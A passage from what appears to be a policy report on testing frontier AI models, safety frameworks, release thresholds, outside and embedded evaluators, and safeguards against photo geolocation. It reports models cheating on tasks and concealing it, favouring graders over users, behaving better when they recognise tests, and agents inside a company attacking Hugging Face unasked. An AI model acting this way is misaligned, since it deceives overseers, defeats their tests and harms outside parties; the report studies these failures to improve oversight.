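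METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. That may well be right, but the outside test then depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

An earlier model, GPT-5.4, raised the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI reports that the model's horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after people reviewed the attempts and METR stopped counting those that had exploited a shortcut. Testers should read a sample of attempts every time and publish the result under each reasonable rule for counting them, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. They should also check their instructions, because METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

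Faulty tasks can also distort scores. A missing file or a wrong answer key makes a capable model look weak. A task that can't be solved honestly may encourage cheating, which may have happened before the Hugging Face attack.

### Good behaviour from a model that recognises the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. This is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that refuses a stalker's request in an obvious test may answer the same request from a real user.

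In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on a training method meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules or working against their users. In tests, the method cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this suspicion made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

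Apollo later tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it believed that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But according to OpenAI, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these cases, compared with 0% of control cases without the incentive.

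Nearly all the answers were correct, so the model must also have answered honestly in the 48% of cases where it showed no signs of suspecting a test. This is some evidence that its good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test, which makes the result more reassuring than the 52% suggests. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Later results are more concerning. In its work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for (summarised in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning at length about its test environment.

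Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, compare versions of a test that differ only in what the model has to gain, and read the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning works only while it is honest, so METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models on how their reasoning looks. Such training could teach models to hide their intentions.

METR also argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it puts developers in an awkward position, because a safer model and one that hides its misbehaviour better could produce the same test results. Telling the two apart would require knowing how the developer had trained the model.

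Tests of ordinary geographic skills are easier to fix. A request for coordinates in a fixed format looks like a test, so the model's response is weak evidence of how it would answer a jealous former partner. Testers should write the way real users do, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details.

### Skills that nobody listed

A test with none of these faults can still miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. A tester working through the nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues would have had no reason to check whether a model could identify a location from a photo of the view from a balcony.

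OpenAI discussed geolocation in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, so the skill was not a complete surprise. But testing a general skill has no natural stopping point. The abilities behind geolocation all improve with general training, so a developer can make a model much better at geolocation without intending to.

One remedy is for testers to set aside time to explore a model's abilities without following a list, though such a search can never be complete. A beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company has since replaced, included a separate effort to identify "unknown unknowns".

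What the tests find also depends on who runs them. A journalist who checks war footage would probably think to try a street scene, while a virologist might not. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly says that outsiders bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model.

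But outside testers face the same scientific limits as developers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" in which the testers worked.

### How much outside testers can see

Outside testers who can use only the released product learn about its dangers after the public has access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access before release.

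| Level | What testers can use | What it permits | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and reasoning, versions without safety training, and a switch for the safety filters | Finding obvious weaknesses and giving basic assurance | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the testers' own data and the probabilities behind each word | Drawing out hidden abilities and measuring them more precisely | Large jumps in capability |
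| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full access to the model's internal calculations | Looking inside the model for hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance | Very large jumps, or when release depends on the results |

Testers also receive more information at each level. At AL1 they learn which safeguards the developer uses and which dual-use topics were in the training data. AL2 adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests, and AL3 adds the full internal reports. The first two levels allow at least 20 business days for testing, and AL3 allows more.

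Testers need time to fix faulty tests and repeat them. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week. In a week, testers can use existing prompts and benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests for a model's particular strengths.

According to the paper, testers with wider access would miss fewer dangerous capabilities. They would also raise fewer false alarms, because they could check surprising results. They could verify a company's claims too. For example, a company might report only how its model performed with safeguards on, which would make the model look safer than it would be if someone got past them.

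Developers have real reasons to limit outside testers' access. Testers could leak trade secrets or take what they learn at one company to a competitor. A dishonest tester could misuse a model without safeguards. Supervising testers takes employees' time, and a longer test can delay a release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors.

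Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and confidentiality agreements. Testers could also work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. The argument is convincing for AL2, since companies have already offered many parts of that access. It is less certain for AL3, because the researchers found no case of outside testers having full internal access to a closed model.

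Confidentiality agreements can also limit what outside testers publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under one, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

AL1 would probably be enough for testing image geolocation. Testers mainly need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, suitable tools, unpublished photographs and time. Deeper access matters more for testing a model that is good at planning, because it might have both a reason and the ability to hide what it can do.

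### Testers inside the company

Most outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before then. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

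Apollo says that testing the final model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack in July, which arose much earlier in development. That is true of the attack itself, but late testing can still give a useful warning. METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and some of the agents in the attack ran on that model, though the warning was not enough to prevent the attack.

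On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He pledged to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access to the company. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the proposed access as "employee-like" and says the evaluators would check training as well as finished models, verify that the company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

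In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is open to question, because Anthropic will pay for its evaluation and the two companies already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

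OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how such limits affect its conclusions.

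Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, calling the September promise an overpromise that the company wants to "quietly walk back".

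Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. Both judgments seem fair. Six people who can examine training records may well find problems that testers would miss in a week with a finished model. But people who can speak only to approved colleagues have less access than employees, and they are less likely to come across problems they had not thought to ask about. The arrangements are also voluntary, unlike an audit required by law, so a company could narrow them further.

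OpenAI's first assessments focus on misaligned models and the systems meant to catch them, so they are more relevant to the planning part of *GPT4GEO*'s warning than to the geographic part. None of the four organisations' announced tasks includes finding out what a stalker could do with a photograph.

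## Setting thresholds and deciding on release

Suppose a developer learns that its new model can locate a fifth of people's private photographs to within 564 metres. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs a capability threshold, the level at which it will add safeguards or withhold a model. It should set this threshold before it sees the results, because a company that has just paid to build a model, and whose rivals are about to release theirs, has a strong incentive to decide that the model is safe enough.

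Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities they test for and what follows when a model crosses a threshold.

### How a threshold works

A usable threshold has four parts:

- a description of the capability level, tied to a harm
- tests that indicate whether a model has reached it
- safeguards that the developer must then have in place
- someone with the authority to decide.

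In a hypothetical example, a developer might set its threshold for image geolocation at the point where untrained people find a stranger's home from her photographs twice as often with the model as with a search engine. Measuring that directly would take an uplift study with about 700 attempts, so the developer would probably use an easier test as an indicator, such as the share of unpublished photographs that the model places within 100 metres of where they were taken. If a model reached the threshold, the developer might have to stop it from giving any location more precise than a city, and a named executive would decide whether that restriction was enough.

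Because developers test at intervals, they need a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore uses "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Suppose the dangerous level corresponds to locating 20% of photographs to within 100 metres, and each new model locates about 1.6 times as many as the last. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 12.5% (20% ÷ 1.6). Otherwise the next model could pass the dangerous level before anyone tests it. If progress speeds up, the threshold has to be lower, and Google DeepMind allows for that.

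OpenAI's handling of its Astra model illustrates this process. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model meets the threshold because a suitably equipped Astra can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without needing human direction at every stage.

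OpenAI was right to announce its doubt without waiting for proof, but such caution only helps if the developer suspects the model might be dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since made closer monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system checks every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost. That cost gives a company a reason to monitor only models above a threshold, so a model it underestimates goes unmonitored.

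### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis published soon afterwards, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level. Astra reached that level about 17 months later.

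OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, this is because most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement yet. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several new practices, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public. Another new practice is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

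Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

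The reasoning is plausible, but the change leaves Anthropic's commitments weakest when competition is most intense. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A company in a close race will seldom have that evidence.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 version also has two kinds of level. Critical levels mark the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The new "tracked" levels are lower and cover significant but not severe harm. So far, tracked levels exist only for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment.

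| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Misuse thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Other thresholds | AI self-improvement | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Automated AI research; stealth and situational awareness |
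| Planning or autonomy | Under research, without a threshold | Part of the threshold for misaligned systems | A general ability that assessors consider |
| Image geolocation | None | None | None |
| Who decides | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |

None of the three companies has a threshold for knowledge of places. The closest Google DeepMind comes is situational awareness. As on Shevlane and colleagues' list, this concerns a model's knowledge of its own surroundings, which has little to do with knowing where a stranger lives.

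All three frameworks address autonomy, but with different consequences. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked model autonomy as a separate category. In 2025 OpenAI moved "Long-range Autonomy" to its research categories, which could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers models that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive on their own. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly to models used inside AI companies in the near term. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, but Anthropic's threshold concerns something worse, sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

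Terms such as "moderate" and "extensive" leave a lot to judgment. Anthropic tries to be more exact about automated research. One of its two tests is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). The rule is precise, but applying it requires estimating what the pace would have been without AI.

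### Other companies' models as a reason to release

When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Similarly, a stalker who can already use one chatbot to work out where a photograph was taken gains little from a second chatbot that is equally good at it.

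But every company can use this argument. Suppose five developers each have a model that doubles a stalker's chances. Once one model is released, each of the other four developers can truthfully argue that its own model adds almost no risk. The first can argue that the others are about to follow, so none of the five has much reason to add safeguards. Yet if all five limited their models' answers, the stalker would have to go back to using a search engine.

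Anthropic also allows the argument but makes it harder to use. It commits to acknowledging when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This seems the better rule because it allows the comparison as evidence but doesn't let it replace an assessment of how much harm the technology does.

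### OpenAI's criteria applied to geography and planning

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. With no published rewrite, the 2025 versions still apply. In paraphrase:

- *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
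- *Net new:* without frontier AI, people couldn't bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The comparison takes into account the scale, the actor and the cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

The table applies them to image geolocation and long-horizon planning. OpenAI has not published such an assessment of geolocation, so the verdicts follow from the evidence in earlier sections.

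| Criterion | Image geolocation | Long-horizon planning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Doubtful | Passes |
| Measurable | Mostly passes | Doubtful |
| Severe | Fails for a stalker, doubtful for a government | Passes in combination with another capability |
| Net new | Passes in part | Probably passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Depends on the harm |

A stalker could plausibly find a woman from the view off her balcony and attack her, but that would injure one person or a family, and the criterion covers only severe harm. In the earlier invented example, a model helped pursuers find 100 more people a year. Even if they gravely injured all of them, the total would take 20 years to reach 2,000, the minimum for "thousands". A government that used a model to hunt large numbers of exiles might do harm on that scale, but it would also need agents abroad and the will to use them,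 and the model would be only a small part of the operation.

Geolocation is easier to measure than most dangerous skills. Testers can state the error in metres and use unpublished photographs to avoid contamination. They have not yet measured uplift, so the tests measure the skill better than the harm.

Whether the harm is net new depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. Untrained people in the Californian test located some of the photographs without a model, though less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But the criterion also refers to actor and cost, and neither a jealous former partner nor a government short of analysts could have bought the same help so cheaply in 2021. On this reading, geolocation meets the criterion for some actors but not others.

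Once a stalker has learned the woman's address, the disclosure can't be undone. She can move again, but that is a poor remedy, and she may not know she needs to.

The route to severe harm is easier to describe for long-horizon planning, because a good planner could carry a cyberattack through many stages. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents kept up an attack for days without anyone having asked for it. OpenAI wrote its criteria more than a year before that incident, and an assessor applying them now would have much better evidence that severe harm is plausible. Human groups can also organise long attacks, but they can't add several hundred members in an afternoon who work without rest, so the scale and cost probably count as net new.

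Planning ability is hard to measure, and METR's time horizon doesn't separate it from persistence or skill with tools. Severity is also hard to judge, because a plan does no damage until someone or something can carry it out. If the company let the delivery agent control only a timetable, the agent could do no more than inconvenience customers, however well it planned.

OpenAI's decision to study autonomy without giving it a threshold was therefore defensible in 2025. OpenAI also tracks part of the risk indirectly. Its description of Astra's Critical hacking ability includes working without a person guiding each step, so a model that hacked well but couldn't keep to a plan would presumably not be rated Critical. But this approach would miss a model that planned well in an area OpenAI doesn't track, such as logistics or the surveillance of individuals.

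### Is the severity bar too high?

A threshold can lead a company to withhold a whole model, which is a drastic response to a skill like geolocation. Geolocation draws on reading signs, recognising buildings and remembering where things are. Ordinary tasks use the same skills, so the company can't remove geolocation without making the model worse at some of them. A rule that withheld the model from everyone to hinder stalkers would be hard to defend when the company could make the model's answers less precise instead.

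Testing and safeguards also take staff and computing power. A company with 30 thresholds would probably examine each less carefully than a company with four. If it can't examine every harm carefully, it should give priority to those it can't correct after release. Companies may still address harms for which they set no threshold. Anthropic does so through its usage policy and research on social effects, and Google through its wider AI principles.

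A harm outside the framework usually lacks the stated level, required test and accountable decision-maker that make a threshold useful. For example, OpenAI's first framework described a Critical level of persuasion, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second framework dropped it because OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for the model's behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations into misuse. These measures may well be useful, but outsiders can no longer point to a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI has promised to act. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, grants that society has to provide much of the defence against persuasion but finds OpenAI's argument for dropping it unconvincing.

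The threshold is also a poor fit for geolocation because the harm is spread across many unconnected cases and victims seldom report it, so a company can't correct the problem after release.

Both sides are partly right, because they are considering different consequences. The bar seems about right for deciding whether to withhold a model, but it is too high for deciding whether to test one. Google DeepMind's tracked levels show that a framework can include a lower tier with lighter requirements. A tracked level for geolocation might require the developer to measure accuracy on unpublished photographs, check how the model responds to a user who has revealed a harmful purpose, and publish both results in the system card. That would cost far less than an uplift study and would not delay most releases.

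### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion. For example, suppose company A scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and company B scores 20% and 60%. Their averages are 45% and 40%, but a company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would average 70%. For the real frameworks, this combined score is 54%, three times the median.

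| Part of risk management | Median | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy long-established practice from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. For analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, which suggests that no company knows how to do much better yet.

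Two of the findings are relevant to an ordinary skill such as geography. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, so they are likely to keep missing dangers that aren't already on their lists. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. OpenAI is more specific, giving a figure of thousands of deaths or injuries, but it doesn't state what probability of that harm it would tolerate.

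Low scores do not prove that companies behave badly. The researchers assessed companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and many of the scores required judgment. They also scored companies against a risk management framework that people at SaferAI had helped to write. The criticism of vague language is the most secure part of the study, because anyone can check it against the documents. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are common where a reader wants to know whether the company will stop.

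Companies do better on a simpler count, in which METR checked only whether the policies of 12 companies contain certain elements. All 12 address accountability, nine state how often they test, eight describe conditions for halting development plans, and seven cover elicitation. Together, the two results suggest that companies largely agree on what a framework should contain but have committed to rather little under each heading.

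The scores are also out of date for the leading companies, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published new versions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges the new version an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security, but calls its governance section thin. That seems fair, since the section is a single paragraph and doesn't name the people who decide. Anthropic has gone further on oversight. Its Trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports, and the company must obtain such a review when a report on a highly capable model omits important information.

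A framework also needs people to carry it out. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot settle the matter, and the framework is little help because it describes decisions more fully than staffing.

### A limit on general ability

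Every threshold so far concerns a named danger. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed broader, shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. A company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one of these limits.

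OpenAI would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gave each of them one half would have a perplexity of 2.

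A limit on perplexity could serve as a trigger without depending on someone having thought of the right danger, because a model improves its predictions by learning about everything in its training text, including which roads join two cities. But perplexity does not show what has improved. A model might reach the limit by getting better at chemistry and be no better at geography, so testers would still need threat models to work out which safeguards to add.

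According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains account for much of the recent progress on planning puzzles. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't include a way to enforce the limits.

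### A model that its makers withheld

In one case, geolocation ability did decide whether a full model was released. Graduate students at Stanford University built the geolocation system PIGEON in 2023. They described the technique in a paper with their professor, Chelsea Finn, but withheld the full model because of the risk of misuse, according to KQED. Jay Stanley, a privacy advocate at the American Civil Liberties Union, named stalking and abuse as obvious threats.

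According to the students' paper, PIGEON identified the right country for about 92% of street scenes and placed more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the true location. A government could use guesses that accurate to learn which region an exile has moved to, but a stalker would need far more precision. No company framework would have required the students to withhold PIGEON, because the harm they feared was far below the frameworks' severity thresholds.

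The students' choice to withhold PIGEON was easier than a company's would be. PIGEON only located photographs, so the public lost little else when it was kept private, and the students had no customers waiting. OpenAI or Google can't withhold a general model's geolocation ability without withholding the whole model. Keeping PIGEON private also protected people only until someone else offered the same skill. A companion model, trained on a wider range of photographs, placed 11.3% of the Im2GPS3k set within 1 km. In the later test by Grainge and colleagues, GPT-4.1 placed 19.1% of that set within the same distance, and anyone could pay to use it. Some of the difference may come from photographs that GPT-4.1 had seen in training, but for a stalker with a new picture, it would probably not have been much worse than the withheld model.

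Stanley wondered, in a KQED report, what a company such as Google could do if students could do this much. At the time, Google's own feature for estimating where a photograph was taken used a catalogue of about a million landmarks, although the company had 220 billion street-view images. Two years later, its Gemini models were among the best at locating photographs.

The decision still had some value. For a while it kept a convenient tool away from people who couldn't build one, and it had almost no drawbacks. It also shows that developers can judge a harm to individuals serious enough to affect a release without claiming that it is a catastrophe.

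### Legal duties before release

The United States has regulated one kind of geographic software directly. In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export to any country except Canada certain programs that train neural networks to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. The rule applies only to programs with particular features, including an interface for marking examples of the object, and does not cover a chatbot that recognises a street in a photograph. It is temporary and lapses unless the department renews it or moves the software to a permanent category, so exporters have to check the current list. An export licence governs who may receive a product abroad, but doesn't oblige the developer to test whether the product is dangerous.

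The laws on frontier AI require companies to assess and disclose risks but leave geography out. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider long-horizon planning, because the code lists it as a possible source of risk. This requirement goes further than OpenAI's own framework, but the code doesn't set a level at which planning ability becomes unacceptable.

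California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, but the "single incident" requirement excludes the harm that geolocation is most likely to do. If a model helped stalkers find 100 more people in a year, each case would be a separate incident, too small to count. The Florida State shooting, with two dead and six wounded, would also fall below the threshold.

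Companies can meet such duties without changing how they set thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the Californian law and the EU code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the amounts of computing power named in the laws. Someone who wants to know why OpenAI released a model may therefore have to read two documents with two definitions. Anthropic also covers the legal definition in a separate compliance framework.

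New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also builds on the companies' own frameworks, according to GovAI. Lawmakers had good reason to start there, since the companies had already done some of the work and know their models best. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that while California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to consider "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to withhold a model at a stated level of accuracy, so the law may encourage the vague wording that makes the frameworks hard to judge.

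## Safeguards and monitoring after release

A developer that can't remove a skill from its model can still limit how much help the model gives and to whom. A company that runs a chatbot can refuse a question about a place, answer it less precisely, consider it in light of the whole conversation, or close the account that sent it. People can also alter their photographs before posting them so that a model misidentifies the location.

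### From a refusal to a closed account

Refusals and less precise answers, such as naming only the city in a photograph, work within a single reply. The other controls depend on what the company knows about the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company combines them in cases of possible violence:

1. The model refuses requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. It still discusses violence for neutral reasons, such as history or prevention, but leaves out operational detail.
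2. Automated systems search what users write and how they behave for warning signs.
3. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context.
4. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the same person from opening another. The user can appeal.
5. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

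The later steps matter more than the first for questions about places, because someone who asks when a building is busiest isn't asking for tactics. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless until someone sees the pattern it belongs to.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a blunter rule for teenagers. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes the company as saying that it will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems "even when there's no sign of violent intent". The rule doesn't depend on judging why a teenager is asking, but OpenAI still has to estimate which users are teenagers. Harmless teenagers lose little if a chatbot won't discuss weapons, but the same rule for maps would be unreasonable because they need directions for everyday trips, such as getting to school.

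None of this helps much with the delivery agent, whose user has done nothing wrong. The company that runs it has to limit the agent's permissions and keep records that the agent can't edit.

### Altering a photograph before posting it

A man used selfies posted by a Japanese pop idol to work out where she lived, then assaulted her. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Hiding in Plain Sight* as a reason to protect pictures before posting them. Protecting pictures is the only one of the safeguards that the person in the photograph can control.

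The usual method is to add an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight for people to notice that makes a model misread the image. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, state the aim as

maximise d( f(I + δ), G ), with no colour value in δ larger than ε

Here, I is the photograph, δ is the change, f is the model's guess, G is the true location and d is the distance error. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and earlier methods often changed them by up to 16, or about 6% of the range, which visibly spoiled the picture.

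The person posting a photograph can't look inside the commercial model that a stalker might use. GeoShield therefore works out its changes on freely available image models, in the hope that they will also mislead the commercial one:

- It asks a vision-language model to describe the photograph without any geographical clues, then subtracts a numerical version of that description from a numerical version of the picture. What remains is a rough representation of the geographical content.
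- It finds objects that may reveal the location, such as a distinctive tower.
- It adjusts both the whole picture and small patches of it, because changes designed for a small image lose their effect on a large one.

Liu and colleagues report that GeoShield consistently protected locations better than earlier methods when they tested it on commercial models. In the same test, GPT-4o placed 7.3% of the unaltered street views within 1 km of their true location and 73.4% within 750 km. Random noise barely changed the 1 km figure, so the protection must come from choosing the right changes to the image.

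The newer method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The method alters a compressed version of the photograph while the diffusion model rebuilds it, so the changes affect features such as texture and style instead of individual pixels. It uses GeoCLIP, a model that links pictures to GPS coordinates, to find changes that matter for location.

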